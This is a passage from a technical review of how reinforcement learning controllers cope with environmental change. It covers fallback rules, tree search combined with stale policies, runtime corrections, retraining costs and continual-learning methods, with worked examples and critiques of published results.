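Keplinger and colleagues found that notifications generally helped, but not always. A planner that simulates possible futures balanced a pole that kept getting heavier for an average of 703 steps with notifications and 149 without. A deep Q-learner, which had only 0.4 seconds to collect data and retrain after each notification, gained much less overall.

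In the Frozen Lake game, the notification made the Q-learner perform worse. In one test the ice became less slippery, so the player moved in the intended direction 80% of the time instead of 70%. The old policy reached the goal in 91% of games without a notification, but when the agent was notified, it hastily retrained and reached the goal in only 53%.

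## Making decisions before a new policy is ready

The notified Q-learner did badly because it switched to a hastily retrained policy. It would have done better to keep its old policy longer, but that works only while the old policy is tolerable, which it may not be after a road closure. Training a replacement can also take a long time. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey, 2022) calculates that a city with 20 ambulances and 30 waiting locations has about 7 × 10^25 ways to position them. The city must keep responding to emergency calls while it trains a new dispatch policy.

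Until a new policy is ready, the operator can switch to a simple rule, search for good actions in an updated simulator, or keep the old policy and correct some of its choices.

### Handing control to a simple rule

A fallback controller is a simple rule that takes over when the operator does not trust the learned controller. The better the fallback performs, the less evidence the operator needs to justify switching to it. In the two-route depot example, the fallback could be always taking route B. As in the domain randomisation example, B is the better choice when the probability that A is closed is above one in six. If B took 30 minutes instead of 15, that probability would have to be above two in three.

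A simple rule can also perform worse than a stale policy, even during a disruption. In the T-REX incident tests, the greedy rule was much faster than the frozen Q-learner on the artificial grid but slower in the Ingolstadt region. Engineers can use such tests to decide whether to install a fallback.

Switching back is harder, because a fallback that always takes B collects no evidence about whether A has reopened. Somebody has to announce the reopening, or the operator has to occasionally send a van to check. Requiring stronger evidence for switching back than for switching away also helps, because with a single threshold, a noisy signal near it would keep switching control back and forth.

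### Searching in an updated simulator

A fixed rule like "take B" doesn't use what the operator knows about the change. If the city knows which road is closed, it can close that road in its simulator and have a program test actions there before each real decision. Monte Carlo tree search, a common way to do this, builds a tree of possible futures, with the current situation at the root and a branch for each action.

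The program repeats four stages many times. In the first, selection, it starts at the root and works down the tree, at each point taking the branch with the highest score

G + c √(ln N / n)

Here G is the average total reward of the simulations through this branch, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number that have reached the point where the branch begins, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches with few simulations, so the program keeps returning to actions it has rarely tried. The second stage, expansion, adds a new situation to the tree. The third, the rollout, simulates from there to the end of the planning period, usually with random actions. The last, back-propagation, updates the averages and counts along the path. When time runs out, the program picks an action at the root, and it searches again at the next decision.

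Suppose route A is closed in the simulator and c is 10. After one simulated trip on each route, the scores are −31.7 for A and −6.7 for B. The program then simulates only B until it has run about 820 simulations, when it tries A again. The Q-learner had to send real vans down the closed road to learn that A was worse.

The search is certain to find the best action if it has unlimited time, but real decisions have deadlines, and a short search on a large problem can choose a poor action. For example, if the journey has dozens of junctions, a simulated van that turns at random will seldom reach the depot, so the first few hundred simulations give little information about which way to set off.

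### Combining the search with the old policy

The old policy contains information that a short search lacks, since most of the city's roads are the same as before. Pettet and colleagues proposed a way to use both in 2024, called Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search. The search runs as usual, and the controller then picks the action a with the highest value of

α Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) G(s, a)

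where Q_old is the action value learned under the old conditions, G is the search's estimate under the new ones, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the stale policy, and at α = 0 it is ordinary search. The stale values are consistently wrong in the same direction, while the search's estimates are right on average but vary from one search to the next.

Suppose route A has slowed from 10 minutes to 12 but is still faster than B. A short search estimates A at −17 and B at −14, so using the search alone would lead the controller to choose B. With α at 0.5, the combined values are −13.5 for A and −14.5 for B, so the controller correctly chooses A. After a full closure of A, the old values favor the wrong route. If the search correctly estimates A at −40 and B at −15, the controller chooses B only when α is below 0.83.

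In the 2022 version, Pettet and colleagues used the old values inside the tree, where they affected which branches the program explored. Combining the old values with the search results after the search worked at least as well and was easier to analyse.

### What the theory guarantees

The argument for the mixture is that a small change in the environment should not move the action values very far. Pettet and colleagues measure the change by η, the largest value, over all states and actions, of

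Σ | P_new(s′ | s, a) − P_old(s′ | s, a) |

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If nothing has changed, η is 0. If some action now always leads to a state that it never led to before, η is 2. When every reward lies between −R and R, they prove that no optimal action value changes by more than

ε = γηR / (1 − γ)²

No state can have a value above R / (1 − γ), so the altered probabilities at a single step can change a value by at most γηR / (1 − γ). Errors in the values of later states add to this, multiplied by γ at each step, and summing them gives the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

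The bound is valid but nearly always too loose to be useful. All action values lie between −R / (1 − γ) and R / (1 − γ), so they can never differ by more than 2R / (1 − γ). The bound improves on this limit only if η is below 2(1 − γ) / γ, which is about 0.02 for the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments. A fully closed road has an η of 2, which gives a bound of 19,800R, while the limit is 200R. Even the mildest change listed for the Frozen Lake game, where the player moves in the intended direction 93% of the time instead of always, is too large, with an η of about 0.13 by the formula.

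In cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the bound is the same for a gravity of 9.9 as for 500, although the old network works well at 20 and fails at 50. This is because the same push from the same state always has the same result, so even a tiny change in gravity slightly alters the next state and makes η equal to 2.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) derives a tight bound on the value error caused by a wrong model, which grows less than proportionally with the error in the transitions. But a tighter bound helps little when a road closes, because the closure can change a value by almost the maximum possible amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a road used to lead to a state that earns R at every step and now leads to one that loses R at every step, the value of taking it falls by 198R.

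The next result concerns the choice of action. Let δ be the largest error in the search's estimates, and let ψ be the gap between the best and second-best action values under the new conditions. The mixture is certain to pick the best action if

αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ / 2

This is correct because errors smaller than half the gap cannot make the second-best action look better than the best. In the two-route closure, A's value has changed by 30 and the new gap is 25. With a perfect search, the condition guarantees the right choice for α up to about 0.42, half the true limit of 0.83.

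An operator cannot check this condition, because ψ depends on the new action values. Pettet and colleagues therefore try to replace it with the old gap, ψ_old. They show that ψ ≤ ψ_old + 2ε, substitute the right-hand side into the condition, and conclude in their Corollary 2.2 that the mixture is certain to pick the best action if

αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ_old / 2 + ε

This step is a mistake because the guarantee requires a lower bound on the new gap, while the inequality used in the proof gives only an upper bound. At α = 1, the condition becomes ε ≤ ψ_old / 2 + ε, which is always true. The corollary would therefore certify any stale policy after any change, including the dispatcher that sends every van down the closed road. A further corollary, on which values of α are safe, depends on the same mistake and allows every α from 0 to 1 whenever ε is larger than δ.

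The correct substitute for the new gap is ψ_old − 2ε, which turns the right-hand side into ψ_old / 2 − ε. The corrected condition can hold only if ψ_old is at least 2ε. In that case no other action can have become better than the old best action, so the guarantee applies only where the operator could have kept the old policy and did not need the search.

Another of their results is more useful. When the mixture and the stale policy choose different actions, the mixture's choice is at least as good if its old value plus its search estimate is higher than the same sum for the stale policy's choice by at least 2δ. In the closure example with α at 0.5, the sums are −30 for B and −50 for A, so B is the right choice as long as the search's estimates are off by no more than 10 minutes. This holds however much the environment has changed, but the operator has to know how wrong a search that stopped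 early might be.

Over a whole run, the mixture loses at most 2(αε + (1 − α)δ) / (1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With γ at 0.99, this bound improves on the obvious limit only if the weighted error, αε + (1 − α)δ, is smaller than the largest single-step reward.

### Results on four simulated tasks

The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Pettet and colleagues trained a version of the Deep Q-Network on each task, changed the conditions, and gave the search an accurate simulator of the new conditions. In cart-pole, the controller earns a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 2,500. In Cliff Walking, the controller crosses a grid beside a cliff, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft.

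They also tested AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, with a network trained under the old conditions. AlphaZero also combines a network with a search, but its network guides the search from inside the tree. The table gives average scores for some of the settings.

| Task and conditions | Old network alone | Search alone | AlphaZero | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity 9.8 (as in training) | 2500 | 846 | 2403 | 2500 |
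| Cart-pole, gravity 20 | 2500 | 918 | 2279 | 2500 |
| Cart-pole, gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1920 | 2500 |
| Cart-pole, gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Cart-pole, pole of 1.2 kg (0.1 kg in training) | 1250 | 803 | 2093 | 1716 |
| Cart-pole, pole of 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1346 | 904 |
| Frozen Lake, 63% of moves as intended | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Lake, 33% of moves as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
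| Cliff Walking, 10% chance of slipping | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Lunar Lander, wind power 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

At a gravity of 50, the old network drops the pole almost at once and the search alone averages 779, but the mixture reaches the maximum. The network's values still improve the search even though they are useless as a policy.

The mixture beats both of its components in only seven of the 21 distinct settings, and equals the better one in the other 14. It matches the search in every slippery version of Cliff Walking and the old network in every version of Lunar Lander. These ties occur because Pettet and colleagues chose α separately for each setting, and the options included 0 and 1. They tested several values in parallel with short searches in the updated simulator and kept the best, which took 80 seconds. In most settings, then, the benefit came from finding out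 whether the network or the search was better, and an operator could get the same benefit by testing both in the simulator and switching to the winner.

AlphaZero beats the mixture when the pole weighs 1.2 or 1.3 kg. It probably scores poorly on slippery ice because its search relies on the outdated network, as Pettet and colleagues suggest, while the mixture's search uses rollouts in the updated simulator. AlphaZero's Lunar Lander scores are not a fair comparison because its training had not converged after 96 hours.

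The size of a change did not reliably predict how much damage it did. The old network scored 500 with a 1 kg pole but 1,250 with a 1.2 kg pole. In the 2022 experiments, the mixture reached the maximum score with as few as 50 simulations per decision when gravity tripled, but had no significant advantage over plain search when the cart's mass rose from 1 kg to 25 kg. Pettet and colleagues offered three possible reasons: they had not tried the right α, the old policy was no longer useful, or the available pushes could not balance a pole on so heavy a cart.

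### How long the search takes

For cart-pole, Pettet and colleagues report that the mixture took 2.6 seconds to run with 5 simulations and 249 seconds with 300. Updating the Deep Q-Network for the new conditions took 430 seconds, and updating AlphaZero's network took 31,800 seconds, or nearly nine hours. Both updates continued training the existing networks, which is considerably faster than retraining from scratch.

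These times are not directly comparable, because the network is updated once and then makes each decision almost instantly, whereas the search runs again at every decision. Pettet and colleagues do not specify whether 249 seconds covers one decision or a whole episode. An episode is more likely, because that would be a tenth of a second for each of 2,500 decisions, a plausible time for 300 simulations of such a simple system. If so, two episodes with the longest search take more time than updating the Q-network once. Pettet and colleagues also say the times include choosing α, but that step alone took 80 seconds, and six of the eight reported times are shorter than that.

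The search has a much clearer advantage on Frozen Lake, where 3,000 simulations took 0.86 seconds and the network updates took 1,866 and 3,900 seconds. Updating the Q-network took about 2,200 times as long as the search.

An operator can use the search to make decisions while the network trains in the background, then switch to the new policy when it is ready. Whether the search is fast enough depends on the deadline. A traffic signal that chooses a phase every ten seconds has at most ten seconds to search. An ambulance dispatcher makes fewer decisions, but once a call has come in, every second of searching delays the ambulance.

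### When the new model is wrong or missing

All of this assumes that someone has updated the simulator. If route A is still open in the simulator, the search estimates 10 minutes for A and 15 for B, as the old policy does, so the mixture chooses route A, which is closed, for any value of α.

Pettet and colleagues relaxed the assumption by giving the search a noisy reading of gravity. The mixture still beat AlphaZero in most of these tests. But gravity was the only wrong value in the simulator, and the planner had information about which value had changed. Noise in one value does not reproduce the kind of error that occurs when a simulator lacks a road closure.

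Later tests by Keplinger and colleagues show how much the updated model matters. In a version of cart-pole where the pole kept getting heavier, the best mixture averaged 1,392 steps with an up-to-date model and 109 without one. In eleven tests with a single unannounced change, where the search had only the old model, a mixture scored highest in just two. Plain search scored highest in both cart-pole tests, and AlphaZero did in four of the others. This was a harsh test of a method designed for an accurate model, and α was fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 instead of being chosen for each case.

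*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from much of the same group, drops the assumption. The agent knows that the environment has changed but not how, and has to learn a new model while it acts. Under the paper's method, ADA-MCTS, the agent acts cautiously at first and becomes less cautious in the parts of the environment it has learned.

The new model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each. The program draws several sets of weights and compares their predictions for a given state and action. If the predictions disagree, the model has too little data about that case. At each simulated step, the program checks whether the new model's predictions are roughly as certain as the old model's were, and whether the environment seems no more random than before. If both are true, it draws the next state from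 the new model. Otherwise it uses the old model and assumes the worst reachable outcome will happen.

Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on three grid games after training with 70% of moves going as intended. When that share fell to 40% in Frozen Lake, ADA-MCTS scored 0.43. Plain search scored −0.88 with an accurate new model and −0.89 with the old one, so the accurate model barely helped there. This is probably because random rollouts on very slippery ice end in a hole so often that they hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones, a weakness that ADA-MCTS's caution compensated for.

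Caution lowered scores when conditions improved. On completely firm ice, ADA-MCTS scored 0.78, while plain search scored 0.99 with either model. In a bridge-crossing game, ADA-MCTS scored 0.18 and plain search scored 0.73. An agent that plans for the worst case is unlikely to try the actions that would reveal an improvement. The dispatcher has the same problem when a road reopens.

ADA-MCTS took 3.7 to 6.7 seconds per decision. The main alternative, a risk-averse search that always plans for the worst case, took 20 to 25 seconds and scored lower in 16 of the 18 tests, even when it had the accurate model. In the later comparison by Keplinger and colleagues, ADA-MCTS had the best score on the most slippery ice but did worse than AlphaZero in all three single-change versions of Cliff Walking.

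### Correcting the old policy's actions

Some controllers have no usable simulator and only milliseconds to decide. One example is the program that estimates how much data a network connection can carry during a video call. *Streetwise Agents* (Soni, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains such a controller on call logs and adds a correction that adjusts each action after deployment without changing the policy's weights.

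The correction, Streetwise, uses a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct short sequences of states and actions from the logs. When recent events are unlike anything in the logs, the reconstruction is poor. With ρ as the reconstruction error, the adjusted action is

a′ = a + k ρ ∇Q(s, a)

where k is a constant and ∇Q is the direction in which the learned action value rises fastest as the action changes. In familiar conditions ρ is near zero and the policy's action stands. The stranger the conditions, the further the controller moves the action towards what its value function rates more highly.

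The value function is learned from the same old logs as the policy, but Soni and colleagues argue that it extrapolates better, because training held the policy close to the actions in those logs. That may be true of a video call, where sending less data is still the right response to a congested connection. The method would not help the dispatcher, because the old values are higher for A than for B, so a larger correction would favour the closed road more strongly. It also requires actions that vary continuously, whereas the dispatcher has to choose between two separate routes.

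Streetwise had the highest video quality on nine of 11 types of network connection, tested with 30 calls each. A conventional estimator with no learned policy did best on the other two. Streetwise's largest gain over the uncorrected policy was 18%, on a connection that lost data at random, but it gained practically nothing on one of the connections that lost data in bursts. Quality also rose by 13% on a stable connection, so part of the benefit came from fixing ordinary weaknesses in the policy. On simulated walking robots with fluctuating air resistance, Streetwise beat the uncorrected policy in 10 of 15 tests, mostly by small margins. Soni and colleagues did not design it for changes in reward.

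Corrections are more reliable when they come from a controller that handles the situation well. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses established simple rules for this purpose. Before deployment, its system, REGUARD, searches for conditions in which the learned controller does much worse than the best of several simple rules. Comparing the controller with these rules avoids wasting effort on conditions that no controller could handle. For example, REGUARD found that Sage, a learned controller for internet traffic, reached 94% less throughput than a standard rule on a fast link with occasional data loss. Across three controllers, the worst cases it found involved performance losses of 43% to 64%.

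REGUARD then compares the two controllers' decisions step by step and produces short if-then rules. Each rule uses thresholds on the current observations to identify a risky state, and prescribes a small correction towards what the better controller did. When no rule applies, the learned controller's action is used unchanged. In one scenario, Park, a program that assigns computing jobs to servers, sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. One set of rules fixed this by steering such jobs to the fast servers.

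The first round of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap on test cases that were not used to produce the rules. Further rounds searched for new failures in the protected controller. After three of these rounds, the average gap that the search could find for Sage had fallen from 64% to 4%. Checking the rules raised Sage's decision time from about 4 milliseconds to at most 5, within its limit of 10.

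This form of fallback is selective and has to be prepared in advance. The engineer decides which conditions the search may explore, and at least one of the simple rules has to do well in them. Outside those conditions, probably no rule will apply and the stale policy will stay in control. A rule also uses only the current observations, so it can respond to a blocked road only if the blockage changes those observations.

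Hè and colleagues also tried continuing to train the controllers on the difficult cases. This often worsened performance in normal conditions, whereas REGUARD's rules slightly improved it. Sage's gap in normal conditions had been under 2%, and the additional training made it up to 15 times as large.

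## Continuing to train the old policy in service

Retraining takes time, so the new policy can arrive too late to be useful. Before retraining a controller, its operator should therefore estimate whether the new policy will be in service long enough to justify the retraining.

### When retraining pays

Suppose the new policy would save L hours of delay for every hour it is in service. The change will last D hours from now, the new policy will be ready in T hours, and C is the combined cost of collecting data, computing, exploring and checking the result. Retraining pays if

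L × (D − T) > C

L should be the saving relative to what the operator would otherwise run, which is usually a fallback rather than the stale policy. Suppose a dispatcher handles 60 trips an hour, and during a closure each trip takes 3 minutes longer under the fallback than under a retrained policy. L is then 3 vehicle-hours per hour. Suppose also that training takes four hours and that the total cost of retraining equals the cost of 200 vehicle-hours of delay.

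If the closure lasts two hours, the road reopens two hours before training ends. The operator has spent 200 and gained nothing, and if the new policy goes into service anyway, it will steer vans away from an open road. If the closure lasts six months (about 4,380 hours), the new policy saves about 13,100 vehicle-hours. Retraining breaks even when the closure lasts 71 hours, about three days.

For the six-month closure, the speed of release hardly matters. Two weeks of checks beforehand would lose about 1,000 vehicle-hours, or 8% of the benefit. If there is no fallback and the stale policy loses 25 minutes a trip, as in the two-route example, the break-even point drops to 12 hours. But installing a fallback would provide most of that gain and is cheaper.

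The need to collect new data can be the main drawback of retraining. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, points out that if an operator has enough data on the new conditions to retrain offline, the deployed system must have been performing badly while it collected them. Retraining in a simulator avoids this if the simulator can reproduce the change, such as a road closure.

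Retraining can be worthwhile if the closure recurs. Suppose the road shuts for two hours every week for a street market. Retraining for each closure would always lose more vehicle-hours than it saved. But if the operator trains once and keeps the policy, every later market day saves 6 vehicle-hours, and after 34 of those days the savings make up for the vehicle-hours lost in training. This works only if the controller can still handle the closure when the market returns.

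### Starting from the old policy

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights because much of what they encode may still be right. Paul and Deshmukh added walls, holes or lava to grid games and compared fine-tuning with retraining from scratch for three standard algorithms. Fine-tuning did slightly better, but in a game with an enlarged cliff, most algorithms failed to converge with either method.

Their own method, ERPO, phases the old policy out. It gathers experience with a mixture,

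π_train = w π_old + (1 − w) π_new

where π gives the probability of each action and w is the old policy's weight, which falls a little after every batch of trips. The new policy starts out random. After each batch, the program multiplies the probability of each action by that action's average return, f, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_new(a) ← π_new(a) f(a) / Σ π_new(a′) f(a′)

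Suppose a trip scores 60 minus its duration in minutes, so that the closed route A scores 20 and route B scores 45. The new policy's probability of choosing B then rises from 50% to 69%, 84% and 92% over three batches. The returns must be positive for this to work, so the example doesn't use the negative of the travel time as the score.

In the game with walls and lava, the closest competitors needed up to ten times as many steps as ERPO. But while w is high, the mixture mostly repeats the old policy's choices. A dispatcher would keep sending vans down the closed road during the early batches, so this training should be done in a simulator. In the published algorithm, w also never falls to zero, so a few vans would keep taking A indefinitely. This is wasteful during the closure, but it would eventually reveal that A had reopened.

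How the agent explores matters as much as where it starts. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods on a game in which a yellow key opens a door until, without warning, only a blue key does. Across this and other changes, the methods that adapted best used plenty of randomness or deliberately sought varied behaviour. One of the strongest was NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights. When deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut, some methods found it and others never did, like the Q-learner that failed to return to a reopened road. Balloch measured speed of adaptation only in runs that eventually adapted, which makes any method that sometimes fails completely look better than it is.

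### Learning while running a computer system

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) studied agents that must learn while running a live computer system. Their main test was a simulated proxy that passes web requests to a group of servers, using traffic recorded on a production cluster. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If a request misses a deadline, the proxy sends a copy to another server and uses whichever result arrives first. A shorter deadline rescues more slow requests but adds load. Every half second the agent picks one of six deadlines, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns copying off. It aims to minimise tail latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish.

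*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter account of the same project, reports that a frozen policy trained on a different workload had 188% higher tail latency on one new workload, and 38% higher on another, than policies trained for those workloads.

Learning in service without a safeguard could raise latency during exploration to ten times the worst level reached with one, and some runs never recovered. Once the queues were long enough, every job missed even the longest deadline, so the proxy copied every job and the queues grew even faster. The agent could have escaped by turning copying off, but the queues kept reaching lengths it had never encountered and did not stay at any of them long enough for it to learn this. A simple rule prevented the spiral by disabling copying when any queue passed 50 jobs and returning control to the agent once every queue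 was down to 3.

The researchers also had the agent explore once for each new workload. When it explored only at the start, it failed on later workloads. Constant low-level exploration produced poor policies and was hard to tune. Exploring once per condition would be enough for a dispatcher only if it had some signal that a road had reopened.

To prevent forgetting, Hamadanian and colleagues trained a separate policy for each workload. The separate policies clearly outperformed a single network when each workload lasted about as long as training took. Adding a description of the workload to the single network's input didn't help, because the description barely changed during any stretch of training. When workloads alternated a thousand times faster, the single network with the description did just as well as the separate policies, because its training data always contained a mixture of workloads.

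They also tried a single Q-network with several kinds of replay buffer, and none worked on every schedule. With a buffer that kept everything, the agent was slow to learn a workload that first appeared late. If the buffer holds a million old records and a thousand new ones, for example, about three out of four random batches of 256 contain no new records. With a small buffer, the agent forgot the old workloads. Drawing half of each batch from a large buffer and half from a small one worked for a new workload, but the agent forgot a rare one during its long absence. With a separate buffer for each workload, the agent remembered the rare one but did worse on the new one.

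Differences in reward size between workloads caused another problem. Typical latency was around 10 milliseconds in one workload and 500 in another. Q-learning squares its errors, so an error 50 times as large counts 2,500 times as much. Training therefore gave the fast workloads little weight until the researchers rescaled the rewards.

### Why the change-point detector failed

Using separate policies or separate buffers requires a way to recognise the current workload. Hamadanian and colleagues tested a published change-point detector, MBCD, which learns to predict the next state and starts a new policy when its predictions go wrong. With default settings, it started hundreds of policies. When they tuned it to start about as many as their own system, it still did no better on a day-long trace than a single policy that did not distinguish between workloads.

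Server traffic violates the detector's assumptions. It is so noisy that poor predictions are normal. In the day-long trace, the load drifted smoothly, so there was no abrupt change to detect. In another trace, the load jumped so often that conditions never lasted the minimum period the detector needs, and MBCD launched policies more or less at random.

Their own detector grouped periods by how many jobs were arriving and how large they were. It worked well enough even when it was wrong 10% of the time, and on the day-long trace the full system beat the single policy by 22% on average. The comparison somewhat favored their detector, because they fitted its groups to the same trace. MBCD also used a different learning algorithm, which may partly explain its poor result. A road closure is sudden and lasts for a while, so it suits a change-point detector better than server traffic does. Shifts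 in demand over a day are more like server traffic.

### Protecting old skills inside one network

A network can forget an old condition because training on a new one changes weights that both depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, makes it costly to change the important ones. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

α Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on that weight, and α sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose the new data pull two weights from 0 towards 1, each with a loss of (θ − 1)². If αF is 9 for one weight and 0.1 for the other, they settle at 0.1 and 0.91. The important weight hardly moves, while the unimportant one does most of the learning.

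Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested EWC on simulated robots that repeatedly lose and regain limbs. The safety cost rises whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward when a condition returns, as a fraction of the reward the agent had gained by training in that condition. The table gives results for a running robot, averaged over five seeds. Constrained policy optimisation is a standard safe-learning method with no protection against forgetting.

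| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replayed experience | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with EWC and safety cost in the reward | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

EWC alone made no difference to forgetting on this robot, although it helped on two other tasks. Replay looks good on forgetting and safety mainly because the agent learned so little that it had few skills to lose and seldom ran fast enough to break the speed limit.

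In a separate test with a robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug, the constrained method's violations jumped when the task changed, even though the safety rule did not, and jumped again when the same task came back. Combining EWC with a safety penalty in the reward avoided the jump, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the constrained method.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the safety cost directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that this did not work because the cost was too weak relative to the other terms. But the reported results are identical, to the last decimal place, to those of EWC without a safety cost. A more likely explanation is that the measured cost is a constant with respect to the weights, so its gradient is zero and it can't affect training however large it is.

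### Holding old decisions still

Another approach protects the policy's outputs and lets the weights move freely. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, introduced a method called Locally Constrained Policy Optimization, or LCPO. It assumes that the agent can observe the outside condition that changes, such as the wind or the workload, which they call the context. At each update, the program picks stored situations whose context differs clearly from the present one. It then solves

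minimise loss(θ) on recent data, subject to D(π_old, π_θ) ≤ c on the stored situations

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the action probabilities before and after the update. For example, suppose the dispatcher takes A 90% of the time when the road is open. An update that cut this to 80% would have a divergence of 0.04, and one that cut it to 50% would have a divergence of 0.37. If an update exceeds the limit c, the program halves the step until it fits.

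In a small demonstration, the shortest path across a 3 × 3 grid runs through a central square that sometimes holds a trap. An ordinary agent forgot the short path soon after the trap appeared and had to relearn it when the trap went away. LCPO trained for 12,000 rounds with the trap in place, yet took the short path again almost as soon as the trap was removed.

LCPO needs only a rough test of whether two contexts differ, not a list of separate workloads or the exact moment of change. It also needs little memory, since 500 stored situations out of 8 to 20 million were enough on simulated pendulums and robots in changing wind. MBCD was again unstable, and in some of these experiments it launched from three to seven policies depending only on the random seed.

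On the server problem, three versions of LCPO had tail latencies of 1,048 to 1,076 on one workload. The best alternative that learned in service had 1,701, and a policy trained offline with unlimited access to the workload had 984. On the other workload, LCPO's 586 to 617 was not clearly better than a standard algorithm's 604. Hamadanian and colleagues gave every method a grace period in which exploration carried no penalty, so these figures leave out part of C in the break-even calculation.

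A dispatcher could use LCPO if its inputs included a flag for each closed road, so that the situations before and after a closure did not look identical.

### Adjusting the policy, then resetting it

Ma, Bian and Ozbay (2026), in *Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation*, avoid forgetting by discarding each adjustment after using it. They simulate the 48 hours before a hurricane reaches Hillsborough County, Florida. Six trucks carrying chargers move between 20 charging stations with queues of electric cars to reduce the time people spend waiting in danger.

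The method first trains a policy in the simulator, then runs it through many simulated evacuations and stores the results. During the evacuation itself, the program summarises each truck's situation in two numbers, the hours until landfall and the number of waiting cars per working charger nearby. It retrieves the 256 most similar records and fine-tunes the policy to make the successful actions among them more likely. Each record is weighted in the fine-tuning by e^(A/β), where A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected and β is a constant. With β at 1, an action with an advantage of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps the fine-tuned policy close to the original, which the program restores at the next decision.

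The table gives the average risk per evacuee. Both versions of the policy also update the trucks' routes as traffic changes.

| Conditions | No trucks | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Departures bunched together | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 15% of stations fail | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% of stations fail | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 45% of stations fail | 10.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
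| Some roads lose capacity | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Road network cut in two | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Road network cut in three | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Fine-tuning helped in every row, although most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest exception is the network cut in two, where the gap is three times the standard deviation. The figures for the network cut in three are low because some evacuees who cannot reach safety leave the simulation and no longer queue for a charger.

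The reset prevents small errors from accumulating and guarantees that the original skills survive, but the controller learns nothing lasting from the evacuation. All the retrieved records come from the simulator, so Ma and colleagues are specialising the policy for a situation that the simulator already covered. If a failure had effects that the simulator had never produced, all 256 nearest records would be misleading.

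### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a long time can lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, because a network can keep its old skills and still learn new ones slowly or badly. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. Over time, some units stop responding to any input, and others come to duplicate each other. Weights also tend to grow, so an update of a given size has less effect.

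Most remedies restore some of the properties of a new network. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues proposed, regularly gives new random weights to a few of the units that contribute least. Other methods pull all the weights gently towards zero or their starting values, or rescale the signals inside the network so that units stay responsive. A more drastic remedy resets whole layers and retrains them from the replay buffer. The controller performs badly until those layers recover, so this is best done on a copy.

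Protection against forgetting can further reduce plasticity. Under EWC, each new condition adds a penalty, leaving fewer weights free to change. Coursey and colleagues tried removing the protection from weights associated with unsafe behaviour, partly to restore plasticity. Reward rose slightly on two of three tasks, but by much less than it varied between seeds, and safety did not reliably improve.

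Loss of plasticity is unlikely to cause much trouble for a dispatcher that is fine-tuned after a few closures a year, but it might for one that updates itself all day. The operator can check by occasionally training a new network on the same recent data. If the new network is clearly better, the old one has probably lost plasticity.

### Scheduled retraining or learning that never stops

Behdin and colleagues argue that a controller should keep learning as long as it is in service. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the controller still receives a reliable reward and the world is too complex for it to find a policy that is best in every situation. They give four reasons why conditions keep changing: the controller's own decisions affect its surroundings, outside conditions shift, operators revise their goals, and situations arise that were absent from training.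 No fixed policy stays best under such changes, so the best agent never settles on one. With periodic retraining, performance follows a sawtooth pattern, declining until somebody decides to retrain and then recovering.

This shows that some continual learner would beat any frozen policy, but not that the algorithms available today would. Behdin and colleagues treat forgetting and lost plasticity as drawbacks of particular solutions, not as reasons to doubt that the problem calls for continual learning. That is reasonable as a definition, but an operator has to choose among existing solutions. In the T-REX experiments, a Q-learner that kept training after incidents began got much worse before it got better.

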